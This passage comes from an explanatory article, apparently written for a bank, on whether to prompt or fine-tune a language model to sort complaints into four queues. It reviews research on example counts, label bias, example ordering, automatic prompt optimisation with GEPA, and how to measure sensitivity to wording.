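These tests have limits that mostly put prompting at a disadvantage. The prompts usually contained examples but no written instructions, whereas anyone building a real sorter would describe the four queues. In the test with swapped labels, adding a sentence to explain the swap helped both fine-tuned versions considerably, but Bornschein and colleagues do not report its effect on prompting alone. The models also answered without working through the puzzle first. Gemma-2 dates from 2024, but the researchers report the same pattern for the newer Qwen-3 family, which they ran on five of the tasks. On a yes-or-no task about sports, a 1.7-billion-parameter model using both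 methods reached 58%, while a prompted 30-billion-parameter model stayed at about 47%, though neither score is far from guessing.

### From one example to 32

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) measured in finer steps how prompting and fine-tuning improve, doubling the number of examples each time, though their main subject is a different way to change a model. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on six tasks that turn one word or number into another, such as giving a country's capital. The scores are percentages averaged over the six tasks.

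| Examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 42.4 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 85.1 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| LoRA | not tested | not tested | 70.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 89.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | not tested | not tested | 68.1 | 79.5 | 86.3 | 90.5 |

Prompting levels off at 16 examples. LoRA is 7 points behind prompting at four examples and matches it at 32, where full fine-tuning is about a point ahead and both kinds of fine-tuning are still improving. This fits the results on BIG-Bench Hard, where prompting and fine-tuning were also close to equal at 30 examples.

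The comparison slightly favours fine-tuning, because Skianis and Likas chose the fine-tuned model's settings using 30 more labelled items, which the prompted model was not given. With four training examples, the fine-tuned model therefore depended on 34 labels.

Close averages also conceal opposite results on individual tasks. Here are the scores with 16 examples:

| Task | Prompting | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
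| Country to capital | 97.0 | 88.0 |
| Present tense to past | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Word to its opposite | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| English word to French | 86.8 | 75.2 |
| Number plus seven | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| Number doubled | 80.6 | 99.1 |

A likely explanation for the capitals and French results is that the weights already contain the answers, so the examples only have to show which task this is. Training on 16 French words can't teach the model the rest of the vocabulary, and it may disrupt the vocabulary already stored in the weights. Training does seem to establish a rule such as doubling more firmly than prompting does. But this explanation is incomplete, because adding seven is also a rule and LoRA did no better than prompting on it.

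Skianis and Likas tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven tasks with 16 examples each. On average, prompting scored 84.6% and LoRA 76.9%. On the task closest to sorting complaints, labelling sentences as positive or negative, prompting scored 96.0% and LoRA 89.7%. These results come from a single draw of examples, but they suggest that with very little data, a larger model helps prompting at least as much as it helps fine-tuning.

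### Hundreds of examples

A million-token window can hold all 1,000 of the bank's labelled complaints, so it matters whether the accuracy of prompting stops improving after a few dozen examples. That seems to depend on the task and the model.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* that too many examples can reduce accuracy. They put up to 1,300 solved maths problems into the prompts of two Qwen2.5 models designed for very long texts, with 7 and 14 billion weights. Accuracy fell sharply once a prompt contained more than about 900 examples, though the larger model was less affected. The accuracy of four other small models rose at first, then fell as the number of examples grew.

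In the same study, three examples in the prompt gave about the same accuracy as fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend prompting when data is scarce and fine-tuning when it is plentiful. The figure of 900 isn't necessarily a general limit, because a solved maths problem is usually much longer than a complaint, and prompt length may matter more than the number of examples.

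Translation shows the opposite pattern. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) tested ten languages with little presence on the web, including Efik and Oro from Nigeria. It scored translations with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one in short sequences of letters and words. When Gemini 2.5 Flash translated from English with randomly chosen examples, its average score over the ten languages rose from 34.4 with 5 examples to 37.5 with 50, 40.2 with 250 and 41.7 with 1,000. Oro gained the most, rising from 23.3 with 5 examples to 42.9 with 1,000.

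However, some languages did best with 250 or 500 examples, especially when the model was translating into English, and two open-weight models sometimes failed with 500 or more.

Translation probably benefits from long prompts because each added sentence pair can supply words that are new to the model. In a puzzle with one rule, further examples repeat what the earlier ones showed. Complaint sorting could resemble either task. If the bank's staff follow four simple definitions, a few dozen examples may be enough. If they also follow many small customs, such as sending disputes about one particular insurance product to Lending, the prompt needs an example of each one.

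Lu and colleagues also compared the two methods on the same model. They used LoRA to train Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, on either 250 or all 1,012 of their sentence pairs. They then tested each version with different numbers of examples in the prompt. These are the scores for English to Efik:

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.8 | 25.5 | 27.0 | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
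| Trained on 250 pairs | 24.1 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 28.2 | 28.9 | 29.4 |
| Trained on 1,012 pairs | 27.3 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 30.1 |

Without examples in the prompt, training on all 1,012 pairs adds 7.5 points. The original model makes up that difference with between 10 and 25 examples, and with 250 it scores 2 points higher than the tuned model with none. So on this task prompting does better even when a thousand labelled pairs are available. However, even prompts with 25 examples relied on all 1,012 pairs, because a search program picked the most similar examples for each sentence from the full collection.

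Training still helped when the prompt contained 250 examples, but only by 0.8 points. Bornschein and colleagues found a much larger benefit from combining the methods, perhaps partly because they trained their model on prompts that already contained examples.

### A large prompted model against a small tuned one

Because OpenAI's fine-tuning service is closed to new customers, a bank is more likely to have to choose between prompting a leading commercial model and fine-tuning a smaller, open-weight one.

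In the translation study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stronger model, scored 33.5 from English to Efik with only 5 examples. The best tuned version of Gemma 3 scored 30.1, after training on 1,012 pairs and with 250 more examples in its prompt. This is weak evidence about prompting as a method, since Gemini might well have improved with fine-tuning too, but it shows that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of method.

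On BIG-Bench Hard the outcome depended on the amount of data. Bornschein and colleagues also prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model from 2024.

| Model and method | 30 examples | About 150 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompting | 72.8 | 76.6 |
| Gemma-2 27B, fine-tuning | 62.6 | 72.6 |
| Gemma-2 27B, both | 72.3 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B, both | 68.7 | 78.7 |

The 27-billion-weight model never matched Gemini with plain fine-tuning. When trained with both methods, it matched Gemini at 30 examples and scored 5 points higher at 150, where the 9-billion-weight model also outscored Gemini. On the eleven other language tasks, a 2-billion-weight Gemma-2 using both methods scored 84.3%. Bornschein and colleagues quote an earlier result of 82.2% for a prompted model with 540 billion weights.

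Google has released several generations of Gemini since 1.5 Pro, and these puzzles are probably much easier for the newest ones. Small open-weight models have also improved, so a bank can't use the 2024 scores to tell which option would do better now. The scores do show that a small model can beat a much larger one once it has 100 or more good examples. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova give a similar figure in the title of their 2025 study, which Ghosh and colleagues cite. They put the break-even point for small specialised models in text classification at 100 labelled samples.

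That matters for the bank, which has ten times as many examples. A sensible first test would compare its best prompt on a leading commercial model with a small open-weight model trained on the 1,000 complaints, ideally with a few examples in the small model's prompt too. The bank's 200 test complaints are too few to show whether a gap of two or three points is real.

### New cases and new kinds of question

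All the results so far come from test cases that resemble the examples. But a sorter also has to handle complaints about new products, and some systems have to answer questions that don't appear directly in their training data. Two careful studies of such cases seem to disagree.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that prompting generalises better than fine-tuning. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of facts, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, then asked questions whose answers follow from those facts but are not stated directly in them.

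One of their datasets describes invented celebrities in sentences that give the name first and then a description, such as the director of a certain film. In the test, the model sees the description and has to choose the right name from four. It was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but after fine-tuning on the same sentences it was almost always wrong, which is far worse than guessing.

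The training objective explains why. A sentence that goes from name to description lowers the loss by raising

$$p(\text{description} \mid \text{name}; \theta)$$

and nothing in it directly raises $p(\text{name} \mid \text{description}; \theta)$. The score fell below guessing because the training data also included a second group of celebrities whose descriptions sometimes came first. The model had learned to produce those names after a description, so it preferred them even when they were wrong. A prompted model doesn't have this problem. The sentence is in front of it when the question arrives, and it can use the sentence in either direction.

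Lampinen and colleagues found the same ordering with syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two statements. From "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", the model should infer that all troff are yomp. The words are invented so that the model can't have seen these facts in pretraining. Fine-tuning did better than guessing, and prompting did much better still. Prompting had a more moderate lead in a larger dataset of 110 animal and object categories arranged like a family tree. Neither method did well when the training data included only one fact about a category, the larger group it belonged to.

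Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better than prompting on new cases of the same kind. Their models learned an artificial language whose fixed grammar rules produce strings of symbols such as digits. Given up to 1,024 sample strings, a model had to tell correct strings from ones with one symbol added, removed or replaced. The score is the chance that the model gives a random correct string a lower loss than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

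After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, all 18 models scored above 0.99. Scores varied far more with prompting, where family averages with up to 32 examples ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Newer and larger models didn't always score higher with prompting. Llama-2-7B, for example, beat the later Llama-3.1-8B. Prompting also did worse when the strings used symbols that were rare in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same. Fine-tuning was much less affected.

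The researchers then changed one to five of the grammar rules and tested the same models on the altered languages. Fine-tuning lost its advantage, as both methods coped with the language that differed by one rule and did poorly on the others.

These findings are compatible because the two studies ask for different things:

| Test | What the model needs to do | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
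| New strings from the same language | Apply a pattern that it has seen many times | Fine-tuning |
| Strings from a language with changed rules | Follow rules that the examples never showed | Neither |
| Reversed facts and syllogisms | Use known facts in a new direction or combination | Prompting |

When the rules change, the examples lack the information the model needs, so it makes little difference whether the model is fine-tuned on them or given them in the prompt. In the tests with reversed facts, the examples do contain the information, but the model has to reason with it, which is easier when the facts are in the prompt.

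Sorting complaints mostly means applying a familiar pattern, so Ghosh and colleagues' results favour fine-tuning for the bank's ordinary cases. If the bank opens a fifth queue, however, neither method can learn about it from old labels. Answering questions about the bank's rules is closer to the tests with reversed facts. An assistant trained on "disputed card payments go to Fraud" might not be able to list what the Fraud queue handles, so putting the rules in the prompt would be safer.

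Both studies have limits. Ghosh and colleagues used models of at most 13 billion weights, without instruction tuning. When they checked their findings on a public dataset of ordinary English, fine-tuning did better than prompting even on unfamiliar cases. They attribute this partly to the models having seen the dataset before, but the result leaves some doubt about how well artificial languages predict results on real text. Lampinen and colleagues tested a single model, and their invented words may have made prompting look worse than it is.

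The weakness with reversed facts can also be repaired. Lampinen and colleagues put the training data into a prompt, asked a model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as prompting on the celebrity questions and better on many of the other tests. The tuned model could then answer without the facts in its prompt, because the reasoning was done before training.

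## Writing the prompt and choosing its examples

Before the bank can compare its best prompt with a fine-tuned model, it has to define the queues, decide whether examples help, select and order them, specify the answer format, and only then let a program search for improvements. Researchers have tested each of these steps, though often on older or smaller models than a bank would use now.

### The task and the labels

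The bank's three-example prompt only hinted at which queue takes priority. A written rule can state it outright:

```
Sort the complaint into one queue.

"Fraud" covers payments, accounts or loans that the customer did not authorise. "Payments" covers transfers, cards and direct debits that failed or arrived late. "Lending" covers loans, mortgages, overdrafts and credit decisions. "Service" covers everything else, including waiting times and staff.

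If a complaint fits more than one queue, choose the one listed first.
Answer with the name of the queue only.
```

The order of the queues now settles every overlap, and a manager who disagrees with it can see which line to change.

Label names matter too. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, asked GPT-3 to sort texts into 14 equally common topics. It chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it generally favoured names that appear often on the web. A name should also mean what an outsider would expect. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of "please revert with the numbers", which asks for a reply in Indian English, although "revert" mostly means "undo" in programming text. Even if the bank's staff call Lending "the back book", the prompt should say Lending.

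### What examples contribute

Examples might teach the model which complaints go where, or they might only show it what kind of task this is. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving models 16 examples with random labels. In the bank's prompt, for instance, a stolen card might be labelled Lending and a late transfer Service. Across six language models, including GPT-3, and up to 26 datasets, scores were only 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels.

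Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the label names with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. These results suggest that examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like and which answers it may give, and that the model can already match inputs to answers.

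That explanation is incomplete, because large models do follow wrong labels when the labels are consistently wrong. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled negative and vice versa. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 got 90.3% of cases right with normal examples but only 22.5% with every label reversed, so it was mostly giving the answer the examples implied. Small models hardly changed their answers.

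The two findings are compatible. Random labels contain no rule, so the model can only rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, whereas reversed labels contain a clear rule. Min and colleagues also tested labels that were always wrong, and the examples usually kept most of their benefit, but the models in that test had at most 6 billion weights. Factors other than size also matter. With reversed labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version never did worse than guessing. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the model's reliance on the ordinary meanings.

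Newer evidence on small models conflicts. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on eight datasets with eight examples each. The model averaged 79.3% accuracy with correct labels and 52.8% with reversed ones. With reversed labels on film reviews, it scored near 50%, so it followed neither the true labels nor the reversed ones consistently. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion weights learned a consistent swap of answers from examples. The number of examples may explain part of the difference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model learned reversed labels but needed far more examples to do so than to adopt a persona.

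If the bank's Service queue takes cases that most people would call fraud, five or ten examples may not be enough to teach the model this rule. The bank should explain the rule in the instructions and test whether the model follows it, or consider fine-tuning, which worked better with reversed labels in experiments by Bornschein and colleagues.

Tong and colleagues offer a theory of how instructions and examples combine. Suppose the model is in effect weighing up which task the prompt describes. Let $t^*$ be the intended task, $t'$ a wrong reading of it, $i$ the instruction and $(x_n, y_n)$ the examples. Apart from factors that do not depend on the number of examples $N$, the odds in favour of the wrong reading are

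$$\frac{p(i \mid t')}{p(i \mid t^*)} \prod_{n=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_n, y_n \mid t')}{p(x_n, y_n \mid t^*)}$$

Good examples can outweigh a badly worded instruction, because each example adds evidence for the right reading while the instruction counts only once. Suppose, for illustration, that the instruction favours the wrong reading by 20 to 1 and each example favours the right one by 2 to 1. These odds multiply, so five examples are enough to favour the right reading by 32 to 20 overall. This advantage can disappear if every example has its own odd wording, because the misleading evidence then also grows with each example. It is therefore better to write all the examples in one format.

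Real models only approximate this ideal, and sometimes they fall far short of it. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples that all had the same label, such as eight descriptions of cats, and then a description of a dog. Accuracy on the dogs was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples included both animals. Qwen3-8B still got 42% of the dogs right when seven of the eight examples were cats, but none when all eight were. When Liu replaced the labels with assorted nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". An ideal reasoner would ignore varied nonsense as uninformative, but these models appeared to treat the labels in the examples as the full list of permitted answers.

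The bank's three-example prompt has this flaw, because none of its examples belongs to Lending. The instructions do list Lending, which may be enough protection. Liu used models without instruction tuning, and in one instruction-tuned model the chat format cut the loss to 18 points. But adding one Lending example takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to take the risk.

Fine-tuning may also work largely by drawing out something a model can already do. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained LoRA updates for 18 models, then replaced each update with a shift that was the same for every input. This kept 85% of the gain on 17 tasks, but only 74% on arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, that the base model could not have known. Examples in a prompt depended less on a constant shift and more on changes specific to each input.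 For familiar kinds of task, both methods seem to rely mostly on what the model learned in pretraining, so Min's result shouldn't be taken to show that prompting is shallower than fine-tuning.

### Examples and reasoning models

Adding examples to a prompt can lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models high-quality worked solutions to similar problems. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, one worked example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

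The models tended to copy from the examples. In one case, the example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each summed to about 18. The new problem used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22, and the model still reused the sums of 18. Wang and colleagues got better results by asking the model to first extract a general lesson from the example, then solve the new problem with the lesson in place of the example. This raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34% to 48%.

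It is unclear how far this applies to a complaint sorter, since a complaint followed by a queue name shows no reasoning for the model to copy. Short examples like these still help some recent models when reasoning is off. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 examples on a puzzle about moving around a graph of fruit names. But the puzzle is artificial, and a model with reasoning on might need fewer examples or none. A cautious bank would start with instructions alone and add examples only if they raise accuracy on its own complaints. It could also follow Wang and colleagues and turn a difficult example into a written rule.

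### Selecting and ordering the examples

The bank can use the same examples for every complaint or search its labelled collection for the ones most similar to each new complaint. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared these options on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, with 200 test cases from each of six datasets. The model's accuracy averaged 74.5% without examples. The table gives average accuracy for the other methods by the number of labelled examples available.

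| Method | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the examples in every prompt | 76.9 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| The five most similar examples | 75.8 | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| A program that rewrites the instructions | 74.1 | 74.3 | 74.0 |

No prompting method was best on every dataset. On arithmetic, similar examples raised accuracy from 54.5% to 66.0%, while on yes-or-no questions about a passage, the prompt without examples did best, at 90.0%. Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best settings on any dataset. These two settings were often similar, such as the same method with 200 and 300 examples, so the result doesn't show that examples are useless.

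Using five similar examples is cheaper than using 200 examples. On the assumptions used earlier, a prompt with five examples costs the bank about $9.50 a day with Luna, and one with 200 costs about $302 (illustrative). Searching for the similar examples takes some computation, but far less than processing 200 complaints each time.

However, the five complaints closest to a new one may all belong to the same queue, which is the situation that misled the models in Liu's experiment. Taking the closest complaint or two from each queue avoids this. It also guards against majority label bias, the tendency Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3 to repeat whichever label appears most often in the prompt. If 60% of the bank's complaints go to Service, a random selection of examples would tend to make the model overuse that queue.

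The order of the examples can matter about as much as the selection. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and found that reordering them moved accuracy between 54.3% and 93.4%. The model favoured labels near the end of the prompt, which they called recency bias. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, it predicted "negative" almost 90% of the time. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) showed that a good order for one model could be a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7% on a version of GPT-2 and 51.6% on a smaller version.

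Models have since become less sensitive to the choice and order of examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 10 sets of examples in 10 orders each on 15 models. Changing the order produced a standard deviation of about 2.0 points in accuracy, and changing the examples produced about 2.3. GPT-5 Nano, the only commercial model tested, was slightly more sensitive to order (2.3) than to the choice of examples (2.0). The study did not include larger commercial models, which may behave differently.

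Two points can be ignored in a first draft but are worth recovering later. Li and colleagues found that trying 16 to 32 random orders was enough, on classification tasks, to reach 98% of the best order's accuracy, and that about 250 labelled cases were enough to choose between the orders. With ten examples in the prompt, testing 32 orders on 250 complaints would take 8,000 answers and cost the bank about $14 with Luna (illustrative). The best order on one dataset was no better than average on another, so the bank would have to repeat the search if the task changed.

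### Correcting a bias towards one label

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to measure and remove a prompt's bias without any further labelled data. They replaced the new case with an empty input such as "N/A", which should give the model no reason to prefer any label. Any preference it still shows must come from the prompt or from pretraining. They then divided the model's probabilities for a real case by its probabilities for the empty one:

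$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \frac{p(y \mid P, x)}{p(y \mid P, x_{\text{empty}})}$$

Here $P$ is the prompt up to the new case. Take a version of the bank's sorter with only two queues, Payments and Service (illustrative figures):

| | Payments | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Real complaint | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Real divided by empty | 0.86 | 1.33 |

The uncorrected answer is Payments. But the model favours Payments even without a complaint, and this complaint made it favour Payments less. Correcting for that bias changes the answer to Service.

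The method raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 points, but later work found limitations. An empty input is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that a model asked whether an answer fits a question may answer yes when both read "N/A", because they match. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found that accuracy still varied a lot with the order of examples after the correction. The correction also left a gap of 40 points in Liu's experiment with one-label examples. The method needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

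A bank without access to the model's probabilities can count its answers instead. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues noticed that most bad prompts produced very lopsided answers. If staff have usually sent about 30% of complaints to Payments and the new sorter sends 55% there, something is probably wrong with the prompt. The bank can see this before anyone labels new complaints.

### The output format

Software has to read the sorter's answer, so the prompt must specify exactly what form the answer should take. Without examples, 12.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on a news-sorting task matched none of the permitted labels. Krishna Kumar excluded these answers when calculating accuracy. That is reasonable in a study of how models learn, but a bank shouldn't do the same. Suppose its software can read 174 of 200 test answers, and 157 of those are right. Accuracy is 90% among the readable answers, but only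 78.5% of all the complaints would reach the right queue.

Format instructions can also fail when the prompt contains unrelated text. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, used a program to search for harmless-seeming text that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. It found a prompt that mixed trivia about honey and the Nile with a format line containing a placeholder for the answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, largely because the model printed the placeholder instead of an answer. The same kind of format line had worked well without the trivia. The bank's prompt lists the literal answers, so it doesn't need a placeholder.

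### Searching for a better prompt automatically

Once the bank has a reasonable prompt, a program can try to improve it. GEPA, the method that Agrawal and colleagues introduced, does this by having a language model read the mistakes and rewrite the instructions:

1. Split the labelled cases into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the starting prompt on every validation case.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
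3. Run it on a small batch of feedback cases and collect the answers, the scores and any comments on what went wrong.
4. Show all of this to a language model and ask it for a better prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it if it does no better.
6. Otherwise, score it on every validation case and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

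If step 2 always chooses the current best prompt to improve, the program tends to get stuck. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that scores highest on at least one validation case, unless another prompt is at least as good on every case. It then picks one of these at random, favouring those that lead on the most cases. Instructions from a prompt that is mediocre overall but good at disputed insurance payments can therefore carry over into later prompts. On four tasks, this way of choosing raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best prompt.

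Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. Both started from Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 runs of the system per task, and GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
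| PUPA (getting help without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA won on five of the six tasks, by a wide margin on two of them. These margins probably overstate somewhat the advantage prompting would have at the bank. The bank would train on correct labels, which contain more information per case than the scores GRPO learns from. The large gains also came from systems that work in several steps and began with one-line prompts. For HotpotQA, GEPA wrote a page of advice on what to search for next, such as looking up the wider region when the first document covers only one parish. Sorting cases into four well-defined queues requires less advice of that kind.

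Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer reasoning models. It raised accuracy on maths problems from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but did not improve HotpotQA for either. DeepSeek's gain came mostly from giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), a search of about 8,000 evaluations found no prompt better than the original. *p1* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that GEPA stayed close to the starting score on hard reasoning problems. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) did report gains of 1.5 and 2.8 points over a prompt that people had already worked on, though the new prompt was 4.5 times as long.

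GEPA seems to help most when the starting prompt lacks something a person could write down and the feedback shows what is missing. In the sycophancy study, the only feedback was whether the model's response matched one person's response, which gives a rewriter little information about what to change. The bank could provide more useful feedback by having staff add a short reason to each label, such as "Fraud, because the customer did not open the account".

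Written instructions also transfer between models better than the order of examples does. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

### The labelled data used in choosing a prompt

If the bank wrote 20 versions of a five-example prompt and kept the one that scored best on 250 labelled complaints, the result depends on all 255 labels. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that choosing a prompt this way is a form of tuning on data, and that a fair comparison gives a fine-tuned model the same total number of labels.

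They measured how much those extra labels help by using only the five examples to choose among an average of 12 prompts for each of 41 kinds of fact. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best available and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. Choosing was harder for GPT-3 than for smaller models, and the selection found its best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. The bank has enough labels to avoid this problem, as long as it counts them when it compares prompting with fine-tuning.

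Choosing also inflates the score. The winner of 20 prompts is partly the best prompt and partly the luckiest on those particular complaints. Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for the gain that would appear if $k$ new prompts were in truth no better than the original:

$$\text{false gain} \approx \frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases used to choose the prompt, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation, across cases, of the difference between a new prompt's score and the original's. As an illustration, suppose each of 20 new prompts corrects 5% of the bank's answers and makes another 5% wrong. Then $\sigma_\Delta$ is about 0.32, and on 200 complaints the highest-scoring prompt would appear to gain 5.5 points. Simulations by Giummarra and colleagues gave typical values 25% to 44% lower than the formula's, but even an apparent gain of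 3 or 4 points would be enough to mislead the bank.

False gains of this size do occur. Giummarra and colleagues also tested SkillOpt, a program that edits a page of instructions and keeps each edit only if the score rises. On maths problems with DeepSeek, it gained 6 points on the 50 cases used to choose edits and 0.4 on new cases. On HotpotQA with Qwen, the score rose from 62.0 to 77.6 during the search, but the test score fell by 3.2 points.

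The bank should therefore divide its labels by purpose. It could take examples and feedback from 750 complaints, choose between prompts on another 250, and run the final prompt once on the 200 it set aside. If staff edit the prompt after seeing a poor result, those 200 complaints become part of the selection data, and the bank will need newly labelled ones for an unbiased score.

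## Measuring how much the answers vary with wording and from run to run

The bank's final score comes from running one wording of the prompt once. If a manager later tidies up the instructions, or the provider's servers are busier on another day, some complaints may go to different queues. A fairly cheap test can show how many complaints would move.

### A test procedure

1. Write five or more versions of the instructions that ask for exactly the same thing, and settle on them before seeing any results.
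2. Have at least two people check that the versions really are equivalent.
3. Run every version on the same complaints, with the same examples and settings.
4. Run one version the same number of times without changing anything. This measures rerun variation, which is the baseline.
5. Report the average accuracy, the spread, the lowest accuracy and the share of complaints whose queue changes. Give that share separately for the rewordings and the reruns.

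The number of reruns has to match the number of wordings because each extra run gives a complaint another chance to change queue. If 9% of complaints change queue across five wordings and 2% change across five reruns (illustrative figures), most of the variation comes from the wording.

The second step is easy to get wrong. The bank's rule "If a complaint fits more than one queue, choose the one listed first" could become "If several queues apply, take the first in the list". But "choose the most suitable queue" removes the priority rule, so a model would be right to change its answers. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, had GPT-5.5 draft the paraphrases, then screened them by hand and finalized the set before testing any model. Fully automatic rewording is riskier. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used software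 to swap medical terms for synonyms, and one swap replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

The bank can count changed answers without knowing the correct ones, so it can use 1,000 ordinary, unlabelled complaints from last week. Ten runs over them using Luna with no examples in the prompt cost about $2, the same as a normal day's sorting (illustrative). Only the accuracy figures need labels. For those, the bank should use the 200 reserved complaints, and it should not then switch to whichever wording scored best.

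### Average accuracy and individual answers

For $K$ wordings with accuracies $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ and mean $\bar{a}$, instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (a_k - \bar{a})^2}$$

Suppose five wordings of the bank's prompt score 88, 91, 86, 90 and 85%. Their mean is 88%, and the differences from it are 0, 3, −2, 2 and −3 points. The squares of these differences add up to 26. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a sensitivity of 2.5 points. The worst wording would misdirect 300 more complaints a day than the average one.

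Some of this spread would appear even if all five wordings were equally good. Suppose they are, and that for any two of them, one sorts the complaint correctly and the other doesn't in 10% of cases. On 200 complaints, chance alone then produces a spread of about $\sqrt{0.10 / (2 \times 200)}$, or 1.6 percentage points.

The opposite can also happen, with no spread at all and a lot of changed answers:

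| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Wording E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint 1 | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| Complaint 2 | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| Complaint 3 | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| Complaint 4 | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| Complaint 5 | right | right | right | right | wrong |

Every wording scores 80%, so instruction sensitivity is zero, but whether any given customer reaches the right queue depends on the wording. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed a measure that detects this. For each case $i$, it takes every pair of wordings and counts how often one is right and the other wrong:

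$$s_i = \frac{\sum_{j<k} |c_{ij} - c_{ik}|}{K(K-1)/2}$$

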